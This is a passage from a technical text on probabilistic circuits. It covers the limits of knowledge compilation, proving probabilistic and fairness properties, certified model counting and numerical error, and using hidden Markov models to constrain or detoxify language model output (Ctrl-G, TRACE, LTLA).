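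The main drawback of putting a rule into a circuit is that the compiled circuit can be exponentially larger than the rule. A common method compiles the rule's clauses, each a list of alternatives joined by "or", and then combines them one at a time. As *A canonical generalization of OBDD* (2026) explains for a related kind of diagram, each step can multiply the size of the circuit by the size of the next clause's circuit. The program therefore simplifies the result after every step, which often, but not always, prevents exponential growth.

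Some sets of rules have no small decomposable circuit, whatever compiler we use. Bova, Capelli and colleagues (2014) proved this for sets of simple rules in *A Strongly Exponential Separation of DNNFs from CNF Formulas*. For example, a network might have n pumps, each connected by pipes to at most three others, with the requirement that at least one of any two connected pumps is running. Each rule involves only two pumps, but for certain networks, the size of every decomposable circuit for the whole set of rules grows exponentially with n. The proof doesn't rely on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption.

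The proof uses expander graphs, which have few connections but can't be separated into two large parts by a small cut, so any division of the pumps into two large groups leaves many pipes between them. The rest of the argument resembles the one for spanning trees. When a part of the circuit multiplies a function of one group by a function of the other, one of the two functions must always keep its pump on for each pipe between the groups. Otherwise, their product would allow the pumps at both ends of the pipe to be off. Such a part therefore covers only solutions in which a large, fixed set of pumps is running. These solutions are an exponentially small fraction of the total, so the circuit needs exponentially many such parts.

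Rules with a simpler pattern of connections are much easier to compile. Darwiche showed that rules over n variables with treewidth w can be compiled into a diagram of size at most proportional to n × 2^w. If the pumps were in a line and each rule involved two neighbouring pumps, the diagram would grow only in proportion to the number of pumps.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that practical rules often contain repeated subproblems, which a compiler can store once and reuse. Their compiled circuit for valid paths across a 12 × 12 grid still had a size of about 10¹⁰.

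A rule that is too hard to compile into a circuit can still be enforced by sampling. Checking whether an assignment satisfies the pump rules takes almost no time, so a program can draw samples from an ordinary circuit and discard any that break the rules. The remaining samples exactly follow the circuit's distribution conditioned on the rules. This works well if the rules usually hold, but is impractical if only one sample in a billion satisfies them. Sampling also only estimates the probability of a violation.

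### Which specifications fit

Propositional rules over a fixed set of variables are the best fit, as long as they compile to a reasonable size. They can cover more than simple prohibitions. In *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits*, Van den Broeck and Choi (2023) ask which day is most likely to have a traffic jam somewhere on the commuter's route. For three streets, the event "at least one jam" is

[J₁=1] + [J₁=0] × ([J₂=1] + [J₂=0] × [J₃=1]),

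and each further street adds only a fixed number of nodes. They also ask how likely it is that Westwood has more jams than Hollywood. A circuit can represent this by going through the streets one by one and keeping track of the difference so far, so its size grows with at most the square of the number of streets.

The same idea works for sequences of a fixed length. Suppose the alarm must never sound for three minutes in a row without a shutdown. A simple automaton, a machine with a few states, can check this by counting the consecutive minutes of alarm without a shutdown. Let Cₜ(k) be the circuit for keeping the rule from minute t onwards when the count so far is k. Then

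Cₜ(k) = ([Aₜ=0] × ([Sₜ=0] + [Sₜ=1]) + [Aₜ=1] × [Sₜ=1]) × Cₜ₊₁(0) + [Aₜ=1] × [Sₜ=0] × Cₜ₊₁(k + 1),

where a count of 3 gives 0 and the end of the record gives 1. Only three counts are possible at each minute without breaking the rule, so the circuit for an hour is about sixty times as large as the circuit for a minute. It also goes through time in the same order as a hidden Markov model, so we can multiply the two.

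Rules about unbounded time don't fit into a finite circuit. No finite record can violate "every fault is eventually followed by a shutdown", because the shutdown might still come later. A developer can require a shutdown within ten minutes instead, but must then decide how to treat a fault in the last ten minutes of the record.

Rules with quantifiers such as "every" and "some" can be written out if they cover a known, finite set of objects, with "every" becoming a long "and" and "some" a long "or". But Meng, Pu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* that even a very short rule can need an exponentially large circuit. An everyday version of their example could be "every computer stores a backup on some computer, and every computer holds some computer's backup". With ten computers, this becomes 100 yes-or-no variables and twenty clauses.

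The solutions with the fewest backups match each computer with exactly one computer, possibly itself, so they correspond to the permutations of the computers. Any decomposable circuit can be converted into one that represents only the solutions with the fewest true variables, and the new circuit's size is at most polynomial in the size of the original. Earlier work had shown that every decomposable circuit for permutations is exponentially large, so any decomposable circuit for the backup rule must be too.

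Counting the solutions of a fixed rule of this kind is easier than compiling the rule into a circuit. A program can always count them in polynomial time because it can treat all the computers alike, but a compiled circuit also has to support queries about particular computers, such as whether the third one backs up the seventh. Meng and colleagues' compiler groups objects and pairs of objects by type and reuses equivalent subproblems. It often produced smaller circuits than standard methods, although no compiler can avoid the exponential worst case.

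Rules about vague concepts are hard to specify even when their formulas are simple. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) compares the logical constraints in a probabilistic sentential decision diagram to moral prohibitions such as the ban on killing another person. The rule "never cause harm" needs only one variable, which must always be 0. But someone has to define harm precisely enough to decide when that variable is 1, and a learned circuit has no ready-made variable for harm because its latent states are unnamed. If developers use a neural classifier to detect harm, the circuit can guarantee that the classifier's label is never 1, but harmful actions that the classifier misses will still satisfy the rule.

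## Proving properties of a trained circuit

A developer may want to prove that a trained circuit meets a specification. Many specifications limit a probability or an average, and we can prove these properties by running one query and comparing the answer with the limit.

Suppose an engineer requires that the probability of a fault without a shutdown be at most 0.005. To check this on the plant circuit, we set F=1 and S=0, sum out A, and evaluate upwards. The node "sounded" has value 0.01 and "silent" has value 0.8, so "inner" has value 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.0495. The root's value is 0.1 × 0.0495 = 0.00495, so the property holds.

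Other kinds of requirement need other queries:

| Requirement | Query | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given a fault, a shutdown has probability at least 0.95 | conditional probability | 0.9505 | holds |
| The average cost is at most 0.2 | expectation | 0.19752 | holds |
| The most likely explanation of a shutdown includes a fault | most probable explanation | fault with alarm | holds |
| Changing the false-alarm rate to 0.05 gives a divergence of at most 0.01 | Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.0109 | fails |

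Each check is only as easy as its query.

The same approach works for some systems that change over time. Probabilistic model checking verifies systems that move at random from state to state, often by computing how likely a system is to reach a dangerous state. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) shows how to turn such a system into an arithmetic circuit if it can never return to an earlier state. The probability of reaching the dangerous state is then a weighted model count on the circuit. Some of the system's probabilities can also stay as symbols, so the answer is a formula instead of a number.

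### Uncertain weights

A formula is useful when we don't know a weight exactly. Let m be the probability that the alarm stays silent during a fault, which the plant circuit sets to 0.05. The probability of a fault without a shutdown is

0.1 × [(1 − m) × 0.01 + m × 0.8] = 0.001 + 0.079m.

If tests show only that m is between 0.03 and 0.08, this probability is between 0.00337 and 0.00732, so the property fails for some values of m in that range. It holds only if m is at most about 0.0506, so the original figure of 0.05 left almost no margin. Further tests of the alarm would have to show that m is at or below this limit.

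A circuit with many uncertain weights is a credal sum-product network, a model that Mauá and colleagues proposed in 2017. *Learning Credal Sum-Product Networks* (2019) defines it as a sum-product network in which the weights of each sum node can vary within a closed, convex set, such as a range of values. The network represents the set of all distributions that the allowed weights can produce.

A program can find the highest probability an event can have by going through the circuit from the inputs to the root and, at each sum node, picking the allowed weights that maximize the node's value. Suppose the probability of a fault is also uncertain, between 0.08 and 0.12. At "inner", the input "silent" has a larger value (0.8) than "sounded" (0.01), so the program gives "silent" its highest weight, 0.08, and the node's value is 0.0732. At the root, the program gives "fault" its highest weight,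 0.12, so the highest probability of a fault without a shutdown is 0.12 × 0.0732, or about 0.0088.

The program can choose the weights one node at a time because no weight is negative and each sum node's weights can vary independently of those at other sum nodes. Without negative weights, increasing a node's value can never decrease the root's value, so the program can always pass the largest value at each node upwards.

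A cruder method replaces every number with a range and calculates with those. For the plant, with only m uncertain, the weight of "sounded" is between 0.92 and 0.97, and that of "silent" between 0.03 and 0.08. Using the top of both ranges gives an upper bound of 0.1 × (0.97 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.8) = 0.00737, slightly above the true maximum of 0.00732 because the two weights add up to 1.05 instead of 1. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) describes the same trade-off for programs compiled into decision diagrams. Ranges give bounds in one pass that are always valid but not always tight. Exact bounds require trying both extremes of every unknown probability, which takes 2ᵏ passes for k unknowns.

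### Robustness when weights are shared

Uncertain weights often depend on one another. A single uncertain number in a Bayesian network might appear at several sum nodes after compilation, and it must have the same value at all of them. *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits* (Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2022) drops this requirement. Each copy of the number can then take its own worst value, so one pass through the circuit gives an upper limit on the true worst case.

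The paper's example is a rule for deciding who gets an expensive treatment. The disease has three strains, one of them severe. At most 10% of patients have the severe strain. Half of those patients test positive, and between 40% and 80% of them have symptoms. The rule treats patients who have both a positive test and symptoms, or neither. The question is how likely it is that a patient has the severe strain and goes untreated.

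The circuit has one node for the symptoms of patients who test positive and another for those who test negative. In the first group, patients without symptoms go untreated, so the program assumes that only 40% have symptoms. In the second group, patients with symptoms go untreated, so it assumes 80%. The result is

0.1 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.07.

But the share of patients with symptoms is a single number v in both groups, so the true probability is at most 0.1 × (0.5 × (1 − v) + 0.5 × v) = 0.05, whatever v is. The limit of 0.07 is valid but 40% too high, so a hospital that could accept 0.06 would reject a rule that was safe enough.

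The limits were much tighter on average in Wijk and colleagues' tests. An exact method could solve 768 of their 960 queries on small and medium-sized networks. On those 768, their upper limit exceeded the exact answer by an average of 0.0018 and took about 2 milliseconds to compute, compared with 626 milliseconds for the exact method. They also tested a network with 70 variables, on which the other methods ran out of memory. Compiling it took 287 seconds, and each upper limit then took about 4 seconds. However, the upper limits for this network were on average 0.09 above the best lower limits they found, so they could be well above the true worst case.

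### Properties that must hold for every input

A developer may also want a property to hold for every input. Suppose the engineer wants the alarm and shutdown readings to stay informative, and so requires that no combination of the two has a probability above 0.875. Checking this requires summing out F and then finding the most likely combination of A and S. This is a marginal MAP query, which is NP-hard in general.

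The most likely combination is no alarm and no shutdown. Its probability is 0.87318 + 0.00400 = 0.87718, so the property fails. But the max-product pass returns only 0.87318, because it takes the larger of the fault and no-fault cases instead of adding them. A developer who relied on this value would wrongly conclude that the property holds.

We can get an upper bound on the maximum probability by finding the most likely readings in each branch of the root separately, then taking the weighted sum of their probabilities, which is 0.1 × 0.9405 + 0.9 × 0.9702 = 0.96723. The true maximum is lower here because the most likely readings include both an alarm and a shutdown in the fault branch, but neither in the no-fault branch.

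We can improve this limit by considering the two values of A separately:

| Alarm | Fault branch | No-fault branch | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A=1 | 0.09405 | 0.01782 | 0.11187 |
| A=0 | 0.00400 | 0.87318 | 0.87718 |

With A=0, both branches are largest at S=0, so the limit is the exact probability of that combination. No combination with A=1 can come close to that probability. The maximum is therefore 0.87718, which we found without checking every combination.

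Branch and bound divides the possible inputs into groups, calculates a bound for each group, and divides a group further only if its bound doesn't settle the question. It always gives the right answer eventually, but with n yes-or-no inputs, it may have to consider nearly all 2ⁿ combinations. No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

### Searching for unfair decisions

Fairness is a practical example of a property that must hold for every input. A classifier might treat people equally when it has all their details but unequally when some are missing. Selvam, Van den Broeck and Choi (2022), in *Certifying Fairness of Probabilistic Circuits*, look for cases in which revealing a sensitive attribute changes the decision too much. They call such a case a discrimination pattern. If d is a favourable decision, x is the sensitive information and y is whatever else the person has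 revealed, there is a pattern when

|P(d | x, y) − P(d | y)| > δ,

where δ is the largest difference we are willing to accept. For example, suppose a bank's model gives people with a certain income a 60% chance of a loan, but only a 45% chance if they also state their gender. The difference is 0.15, so this is a pattern if δ is 0.1.

Each difference is easy to compute because it only involves marginals. The difficulty is the number of cases. With twenty yes-or-no features, each of which a person may answer or leave blank, there are 3²⁰ possible sets of answers, or about 3.5 billion.

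Selvam and colleagues use a branch-and-bound search that starts with no answers and adds one at a time. At each step, the program calculates how high and how low the probability of a favourable decision could go if the person answered more questions, both with and without the sensitive information. If the most extreme values differ by no more than δ, the program can skip every case that extends the current answers.

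The program can calculate these limits from complete sets of answers alone, because the probability given a partial set is an average over the ways to complete it. It then maximises the ratio of two circuits, one for people who get a favourable decision and one for people who don't. This takes at most quadratic time if the decision variable is at the top of the circuit and the two circuits are compatible and deterministic. With these restrictions, calculating the limits avoids the hard combination of summing and maximising, but the search as a whole can still take exponential time.

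A circuit can score well on common fairness tests and still contain these patterns. Selvam and colleagues trained circuits on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether people will reoffend, before and after altering the data to make it fairer. Statistical parity compares how often different groups get a favourable decision (0 is perfectly equal). On this measure, the circuit trained on the original data scored 0.183, and one trained on an altered version scored 0.019. The second circuit also scored 0 on equalized odds, another standard test, but it had 659 patterns with a difference above 0.05, the largest being 0.225.

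Hundreds of patterns are hard to review, so Selvam and colleagues also looked for patterns that could each represent many others. In another circuit trained on COMPAS, 1,164 patterns had a difference above 0.1. One pattern, in which an unmarried person with a low-to-medium supervision level reveals their marital status, represented 512 of them, because adding any other information about such a person still produced a pattern.

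The exact search was slow even on small problems. Finding the largest difference on COMPAS, which had seven features after preparation, took 24.4 seconds, compared with 40.2 seconds for checking every case. On Adult, an income dataset with 13 features, it had to explore about three quarters of all cases. In ten minutes on Adult, a random search found 113,763 patterns with a difference above 0.05, while the exact search found 37,167. But a random search can't prove that a model has no such patterns. Selvam and colleagues call this "a very hard problem", and their results suggest that the exact search would be impractical for a model with many more features.

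A developer can instead build some kinds of fairness into a circuit. For example, they could assume that the decisions in the data are biased versions of fair decisions that nobody recorded. They then add a latent variable for the fair decision and use a product node to make it independent of the sensitive attributes. Statistical parity holds exactly for this variable, whatever weights the circuit learns. However, they can't be sure that the variable represents a fair decision, because training only fits the circuit to the recorded decisions. The variable could also depend on a sensitive attribute among people with the same income, so discrimination patterns remain possible.

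### Asking the same question about a neural network

Researchers also try to prove probabilistic properties of neural networks. They usually assume the input follows a known distribution, such as a fixed value plus Gaussian noise, and ask how likely the network's output is to be safe. No general method can calculate this probability exactly in reasonable time, so they look for guaranteed upper and lower bounds on it.

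In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the space of possible inputs into boxes. For each box, a program called CROWN calculates limits on the network's output. These limits may show that every input in the box is safe, or that every input is unsafe. If they show neither, the method divides the box again. The total probability of the safe boxes is a lower limit on the probability of a safe output, and 1 minus the total for the unsafe boxes is an upper limit.

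Where the cuts are placed makes a large difference to the running time. Li and colleagues first run the network on random inputs to find roughly where safe outputs turn into unsafe ones, then cut near that boundary. They tested nine networks from ACAS Xu, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions. For one of them, they proved in 47 seconds that the probability of a safe output is at least 0.9847. A simpler method, which always cuts a box in half along its longest side, did not finish within two hours on any of the nine.

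Splitting up the input space becomes impractical when there are many inputs, as with images. Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, instead split the problem into cases according to how individual neurons behave. Each neuron in their networks outputs zero if its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged otherwise. Assuming one of these cases makes the neuron linear, which tightens the bounds on the network's output. Wang and Tsiotras took correctly classified images, added a little noise, and asked whether the classification would stay correct with probability at least 0.95.

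| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Result | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 6 layers of 50 neurons | limits 0.015 to 0.076 apart | 47 to 386 seconds | Li and colleagues |
| Rocket landing | 9 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | limits 0.079 to 0.652 apart | 13 to 34 seconds | Li and colleagues |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | 57% of cases settled | 65 seconds on average | Wang and Tsiotras |
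| Small photographs | 3,072 | 10 layers of 1,024 neurons | all cases settled | 7 seconds on average | Wang and Tsiotras |
| Small photographs (convolutional) | 3,072 | 4 layers of 32 channels | 33% of cases settled | 85 seconds on average | Wang and Tsiotras |

The image results are for the better of the two versions of Wang and Tsiotras's method in each case, with a time limit of 120 seconds. On aircraft networks with only five inputs, their method settled 48% of cases, while the older approach of dividing up the input space settled 92%.

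The largest of these networks have roughly ten million weights, thousands of times fewer than today's leading language models. The image results are also not complete proofs, because Wang and Tsiotras estimated the probabilities from random samples when calculating them exactly took too long. They report a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

A circuit with billions of weights can answer a marginal query exactly in a single pass, but this is a different task from proving properties of a neural network. The circuit represents a whole distribution, while the neural network only makes decisions about inputs, and researchers choose the distribution of those inputs. An exact answer about a circuit proves nothing about a separate neural network that makes the decisions. If the neural network is the more accurate model, even loose bounds on its behaviour may be more useful than exact answers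 about the circuit.

### What we have to trust

An exact answer is a proof only if the circuit has the right structure and the software works correctly. A program can easily check two of the structural properties, smoothness and decomposability, by working out the scope of every node from the inputs upwards and comparing the children's scopes at each sum and product.

Determinism can be much harder to check. In the plant circuit, the indicators make it obvious. But if a sum node has no such indicators and its inputs are large circuits that group their variables differently, checking determinism can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution.

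If a program has translated a rule or a Bayesian network into a circuit, we also have to trust that program, called a compiler. (A circuit learned directly from data has no original to compare it with.) Compilers for logical formulas are complex and highly optimised, so they may contain mistakes. *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check the result without trusting the compiler. A program produces a certificate along with the circuit, and a much simpler program checks the certificate.

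The certificate has to prove that the circuit is equivalent to the original formula, and that its sums are deterministic. The checker confirms decomposability itself by keeping track of scopes. Take the rule "no fault, or no alarm, or a shutdown", which we compiled earlier as

[F=0] + [F=1] × ([A=0] + [A=1] × [S=1]).

The proofs work by assuming the opposite of what we want to show and following the consequences:

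- **The circuit allows nothing that the rule forbids.** Suppose an assignment breaks the rule, so F=1, A=1 and S=0. Then [A=1] × [S=1] is 0 and [A=0] is 0, so the bracket is 0. Since [F=0] is also 0, the whole circuit is 0.
- **The circuit allows everything that the rule allows.** Suppose the circuit is 0. Then [F=0] is 0, so F=1, and the bracket must be 0. This means that A=1 and S=0, which breaks the rule.
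- **The main sum is deterministic.** Suppose both of its inputs are 1. The first requires F=0 and the second requires F=1, which is impossible.

A certificate for a larger formula may need many intermediate steps, but the checker only has to check each one mechanically. If the program that writes the certificate makes a mistake, the checker will reject the certificate.

The checker could contain a mistake too, so Bryant and colleagues proved it correct in Lean 4, a proof assistant (a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs that the computer checks). They also proved the program that calculates the count correct, including for weighted counts. We still have to trust Lean itself. The code that reads the input files is unverified, but a user can print what the program read and compare it with the originals.

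This care was justified, because Bryant and colleagues found that an earlier checking system, by other researchers, could accept a wrong circuit. That system used a rule from programs that decide whether a formula has any solution. The rule allows steps that remove solutions as long as at least one remains. For example, the formula "x₁ or x₃" has six solutions over three variables, and adding the condition "x₂ or not x₃" reduces this to four. The rule allows this step, which doesn't change whether a solution exists but makes the count wrong. Bryant and colleagues also found a flaw in their own rules while trying to prove them correct.

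Their tools could handle all but the largest circuits that a leading compiler, D4, produced for formulas from a 2022 competition. For most formulas, the verified checker took at most four times as long as an unverified one designed for speed.

*Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (2024) extends formal certification to approximate counts. *count-catcher* (2026) turns a certificate of the kind Bryant and colleagues designed into a theorem in Lean. A user who also proves that the formula correctly describes a set of objects, such as the safe configurations of a machine, gets a theorem about how many there are. That proof also protects against mistakes in translating the problem into logic. The tool doesn't yet support weighted counts, which we need for probabilities.

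### Rounding errors

Computers usually store numbers with about 16 significant digits, so almost every step of a calculation introduces a small rounding error, and a circuit may need billions of steps. *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (Bryant, 2025) proves that the errors stay small if no weight is negative and every sum is a choice between the two values of one variable.

Adding two positive numbers can't increase the relative error much, because the relative error of the total is at most the larger of the two, plus a little rounding. Multiplying two numbers roughly adds their relative errors. But the inputs of a product share no variables, so the total error grows only in proportion to the number of variables, however many steps the calculation takes. With n variables, the number of correct digits is at least

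15.95 − log₁₀ n − 0.85.

For ten million variables, this guarantees eight correct digits, which would be more than enough to distinguish 0.00495 from the engineer's limit of 0.005. For circuits with other kinds of sums, a program can calculate a similar guarantee from the circuit's structure.

A more common problem is that numbers become too large or too small for the computer to store. This happened with ordinary arithmetic in 628 of Bryant's 1,000 tests, and in 209 of those the result became zero. In a safety check, such an error would make a very unlikely failure look impossible. Bryant solved the problem by storing the size of each number separately, which made the calculation only 7% slower. Exact fractions would avoid rounding, but they took about 90 times as long on average and ran out of memory in 50 of the tests.

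The guarantee doesn't apply to circuits with negative weights, because subtraction can destroy all the correct digits. For example, if a computer adds 1 to 10⁻²⁰ and then subtracts 1, ordinary floating-point arithmetic gives 0 instead of 10⁻²⁰. Bryant's program calculates a range certain to contain the true answer, and repeats the calculation with more digits if the range is too wide. If that still isn't enough, it uses exact fractions. Negative weights can make a circuit exponentially smaller, but verifying its answers can take more computation.

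## Using a circuit to constrain or check a neural network

A proof about a circuit does not apply to a separate neural network, but developers can connect the two so that the circuit controls or checks the network's output. Most of this work concerns language models. The guarantee depends on the design, and no design explains what happens inside the network.

### Why blocking invalid words is not enough

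A language model writes one token at a time. The simplest way to enforce a rule on its text is masking. At each step, a program assigns zero probability to every token that would make the rule impossible to satisfy, and rescales the rest. The finished text obeys the rule, but masking can badly distort the model's distribution over texts.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which masking distorts a model's probabilities. Suppose a model writes five binary digits, choosing 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, and a rule allows only 00000 and the sixteen strings that start with 1. The model gives all seventeen strings the same probability, so each should have probability 1/17 once we impose the rule. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros, so 00000 has probability 1/2.

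To avoid this, a program has to weigh each token by the chance that the finished text will obey the rule. If α stands for the rule, Bayes' rule gives

p(next token | text so far, α) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × p(α | text so far, next token).

After a 0, four more random digits satisfy the rule with probability 1/16, and after a 1 they always do. The weights are 1/2 × 1/16 and 1/2 × 1, so 0 gets the correct probability, 1/17. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves the general result and identifies it as a version of Doob's h-transform, a standard tool for conditioning random processes.

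Van den Broeck's group computes the second factor from the "digital twin" mentioned earlier, a circuit trained to imitate the language model.

### Looking ahead with a hidden Markov model

Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, presented a system of this kind called Ctrl-G. It works in three steps:

1. A program draws millions of texts from the language model and trains a hidden Markov model (HMM), which is a circuit, on them.
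2. The user's rule becomes a finite automaton, which keeps track of how much of the rule the text has satisfied.
3. At each token, the program uses the HMM to compute the probability that the automaton will end in an accepting state, and multiplies the language model's probabilities by it.

The formula is

p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, α) ∝ p_LM(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) × p_HMM(α | x₁…xₜ).

Suppose a language model writes a three-word log for the plant using the words "normal", "alarm" and "shutdown", and the log must mention a shutdown. The automaton needs only two states, "not yet" and "done". Suppose also that the HMM has two hidden states:

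| Hidden state | Probability at the first word | Probability of staying in this state | "normal" | "alarm" | "shutdown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The program works backwards from the end. If one word is left and "shutdown" has not yet appeared, the HMM has to be in state 2 for the last word and produce "shutdown". The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 from state 1 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from state 2.

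With two words left, the chance of producing "shutdown" depends on which state the HMM moves to next. If it moves to state 1, it can't produce "shutdown" yet, and the last word will be "shutdown" with probability 0.1. If it moves to state 2, it produces "shutdown" immediately with probability 0.5, or only as the last word with probability 0.5 × 0.4, for a total of 0.7. The chance of success is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22 if the HMM is currently in state 1, and 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.58 if it is currently in state 2.

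In general, if V(z, s) is the probability of success from hidden state z and automaton state s, then

Vₜ(z, s) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) Σ_x p(x | z′) Vₜ₊₁(z′, s′),

where s′ is the automaton's state after it reads the token x. At the end of the text, V is 1 if s is an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

We can now reweight the first word. If it is "normal", the HMM must be in state 1, so the chance of success is 0.22. If it is "alarm", the HMM could be in either state, with weights 0.8 × 0.1 and 0.2 × 0.5, so the weighted average chance of success is 0.42.

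| First word | Language model | Chance of a shutdown in the log | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.176 | 0.609 |
| alarm | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.063 | 0.218 |
| shutdown | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.173 |

The values of V don't depend on what the language model writes, so the program computes them once and looks them up at each step. The total time for a text is at most proportional to the product of its length, the number of edges in the automaton, and the square of the number of hidden states.

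The log will always contain the word "shutdown", even if the HMM is poor. If neither of the first two words is "shutdown", every choice for the last word except "shutdown" gets probability zero. This guarantee depends only on the automaton and covers the rule as the user encoded it, for texts up to a fixed maximum length.

The probabilities of the different valid logs are only approximate. Suppose that, after "alarm", the language model would go on to write "shutdown" 90% of the time instead of 42%. The correct probability of starting with "alarm" would be 0.374, but the program uses 0.218. Every log would still obey the rule, but too few would start with "alarm". In ExplainFuzz, the software-testing tool that Baiget and colleagues built, the circuit generates the text itself, so conditioning it requires no such approximation, but the quality of the text is limited by the quality of the circuit.

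### What Ctrl-G achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested Ctrl-G as a writing assistant for short stories. It had to continue a passage, or fill a gap in the middle, while including up to three given phrases, keeping to a word limit, or both. The language model was TULU2-7B, with 7 billion parameters. They trained an HMM with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters on 5 million texts generated by the language model. Human raters scored the quality of each text from 1 to 5 without knowing the constraints. A text counted as satisfactory overall if it met the constraints and scored above 3.

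| | Continuing: constraints met | Continuing: satisfactory | Filling a gap: constraints met | Filling a gap: satisfactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2-7B alone | 23% | 21% | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 43% | 43% | 29% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 56% | 36% | 24% |
| Ctrl-G | 100% | 92% | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations than Ctrl-G, with an average quality of 4.40 compared with 4.08, but it often missed the constraints. Current language models follow instructions much better than GPT-4 did, so the gap in meeting constraints would probably be smaller today, although a prompt alone still can't guarantee that the output will satisfy them.

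Using an automaton greatly widens the range of constraints a user can set. An automaton that requires a phrase is only about as large as the phrase, and standard methods can combine automata with "and", "or" and "not". To fill gaps in a text, the user requires the existing phrases to appear in order. Zhang and colleagues also compare Ctrl-G with a masking tool on a sentence that must end in "in the park". The masking tool produced a garbled fragment with the phrase stuck on the end, while Ctrl-G wrote "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

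### Steering text towards a vaguer quality

An automaton cannot recognise politeness, so *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces it with a classifier that estimates how likely a finished text is to have a quality such as non-toxicity. The HMM then computes the classifier's average score over all possible continuations.

This average is tractable only if the classifier is simple enough. TRACE gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights. If an insult has weight 0.2 and every other word has weight 1, a text with two insults scores 0.04. The backward pass then works as before, except that each token contributes its weight instead of moving an automaton to a new state.

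Weng and colleagues trained HMMs with 4,096 hidden states on 10 million texts from each of two language models, GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2B. They gave the language models prompts that tend to elicit toxic language and generated 25 continuations of each prompt. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic. The main competing method, DPO, fine-tunes the language model itself on pairs of better and worse texts.

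| | GPT-2 Large | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.4% | 23% |
| DPO | 2.6% | 6% |
| TRACE | 2.6% | 2% |

With GPT-2, an extra adjustment during generation reduced TRACE's figure to 1.6%. TRACE kept the text nearly as varied as the original model's, whereas DPO made it more repetitive. Generating text with TRACE took about 10% longer than with the language model alone.

The toxicity scores came from Perspective, an automatic scoring service that also supplied the training scores for TRACE's classifier. TRACE may therefore have learned partly to avoid words that Perspective scores as toxic. As a separate check, Weng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate the Gemma texts from 1 (toxic) to 5 (non-toxic). TRACE scored 4.69, DPO 4.65 and the original model 4.39, so TRACE improved on the original model but was hardly better than DPO.

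TRACE does not guarantee anything about its output. The average score is exact for the HMM and the classifier, but the HMM only approximates the language model and the classifier only approximates toxicity. The classifier weights each word separately, so it misses most of how context affects meaning. When Weng and colleagues compared classifiers with Perspective's scores, theirs had an error of 0.386 and a neural classifier had an error of 0.007. They point out that TRACE still beat earlier systems with neural classifiers, which suggests that looking ahead accurately can matter more than judging the finished text accurately.

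Steering text toward a new quality requires training only a new classifier, because the HMM stays the same. Weng and colleagues trained classifiers for 76 characters, such as Abraham Lincoln and Thor, in about three seconds each. They then used the same classifiers to score the resulting texts, so the good scores are weak evidence that the texts were in character.

### Better forecasts and richer rules

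The HMM is the weak point of both systems. Its forecast depends on the text so far only through the current hidden state, so by the log₂ h limit described earlier, even Ctrl-G's 32,768 states can carry only 15 bits about the past. *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an HMM made almost the same predictions whether a sentence began with someone firing a coach or an employee, although words such as "season" and "game" are much more likely after "coach".

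Their system, LTLA, uses the language model to process the text so far and the HMM to predict the text that follows. A small neural layer turns the language model's internal representation of the text into probabilities for the HMM's current hidden state. The rest of the HMM stays fixed, so the backward pass is still exact and reusable. The 15-bit limit would still apply to an HMM of that size, but LTLA makes better use of those bits.

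LTLA predicted continuations better than an ordinary HMM, reducing perplexity by roughly 10–15%. On CommonGen, a benchmark in which a sentence must use several given words, both types of HMM met every constraint. LTLA's sentences were closer to human ones, with a BLEU-4 score of 0.321 instead of 0.290. But Ctrl-G had already reached 0.315, so the gain over the best earlier result was small. The share of prompts with a toxic continuation barely changed, from 1.6% to 1.5%.

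Several projects in 2026 extended the range of rules. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) uses pushdown automata, which have a memory for nested structures such as matching brackets. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) uses nondeterministic automata, which can follow several paths at once and so are sometimes much smaller than equivalent deterministic ones. Because several paths may accept the same text, summing over paths could count a text more than once. The method therefore uses samples to estimate the probability, under the HMM, that the text will satisfy the rule. This estimate is a second approximation, since the HMM itself only approximates the language model.

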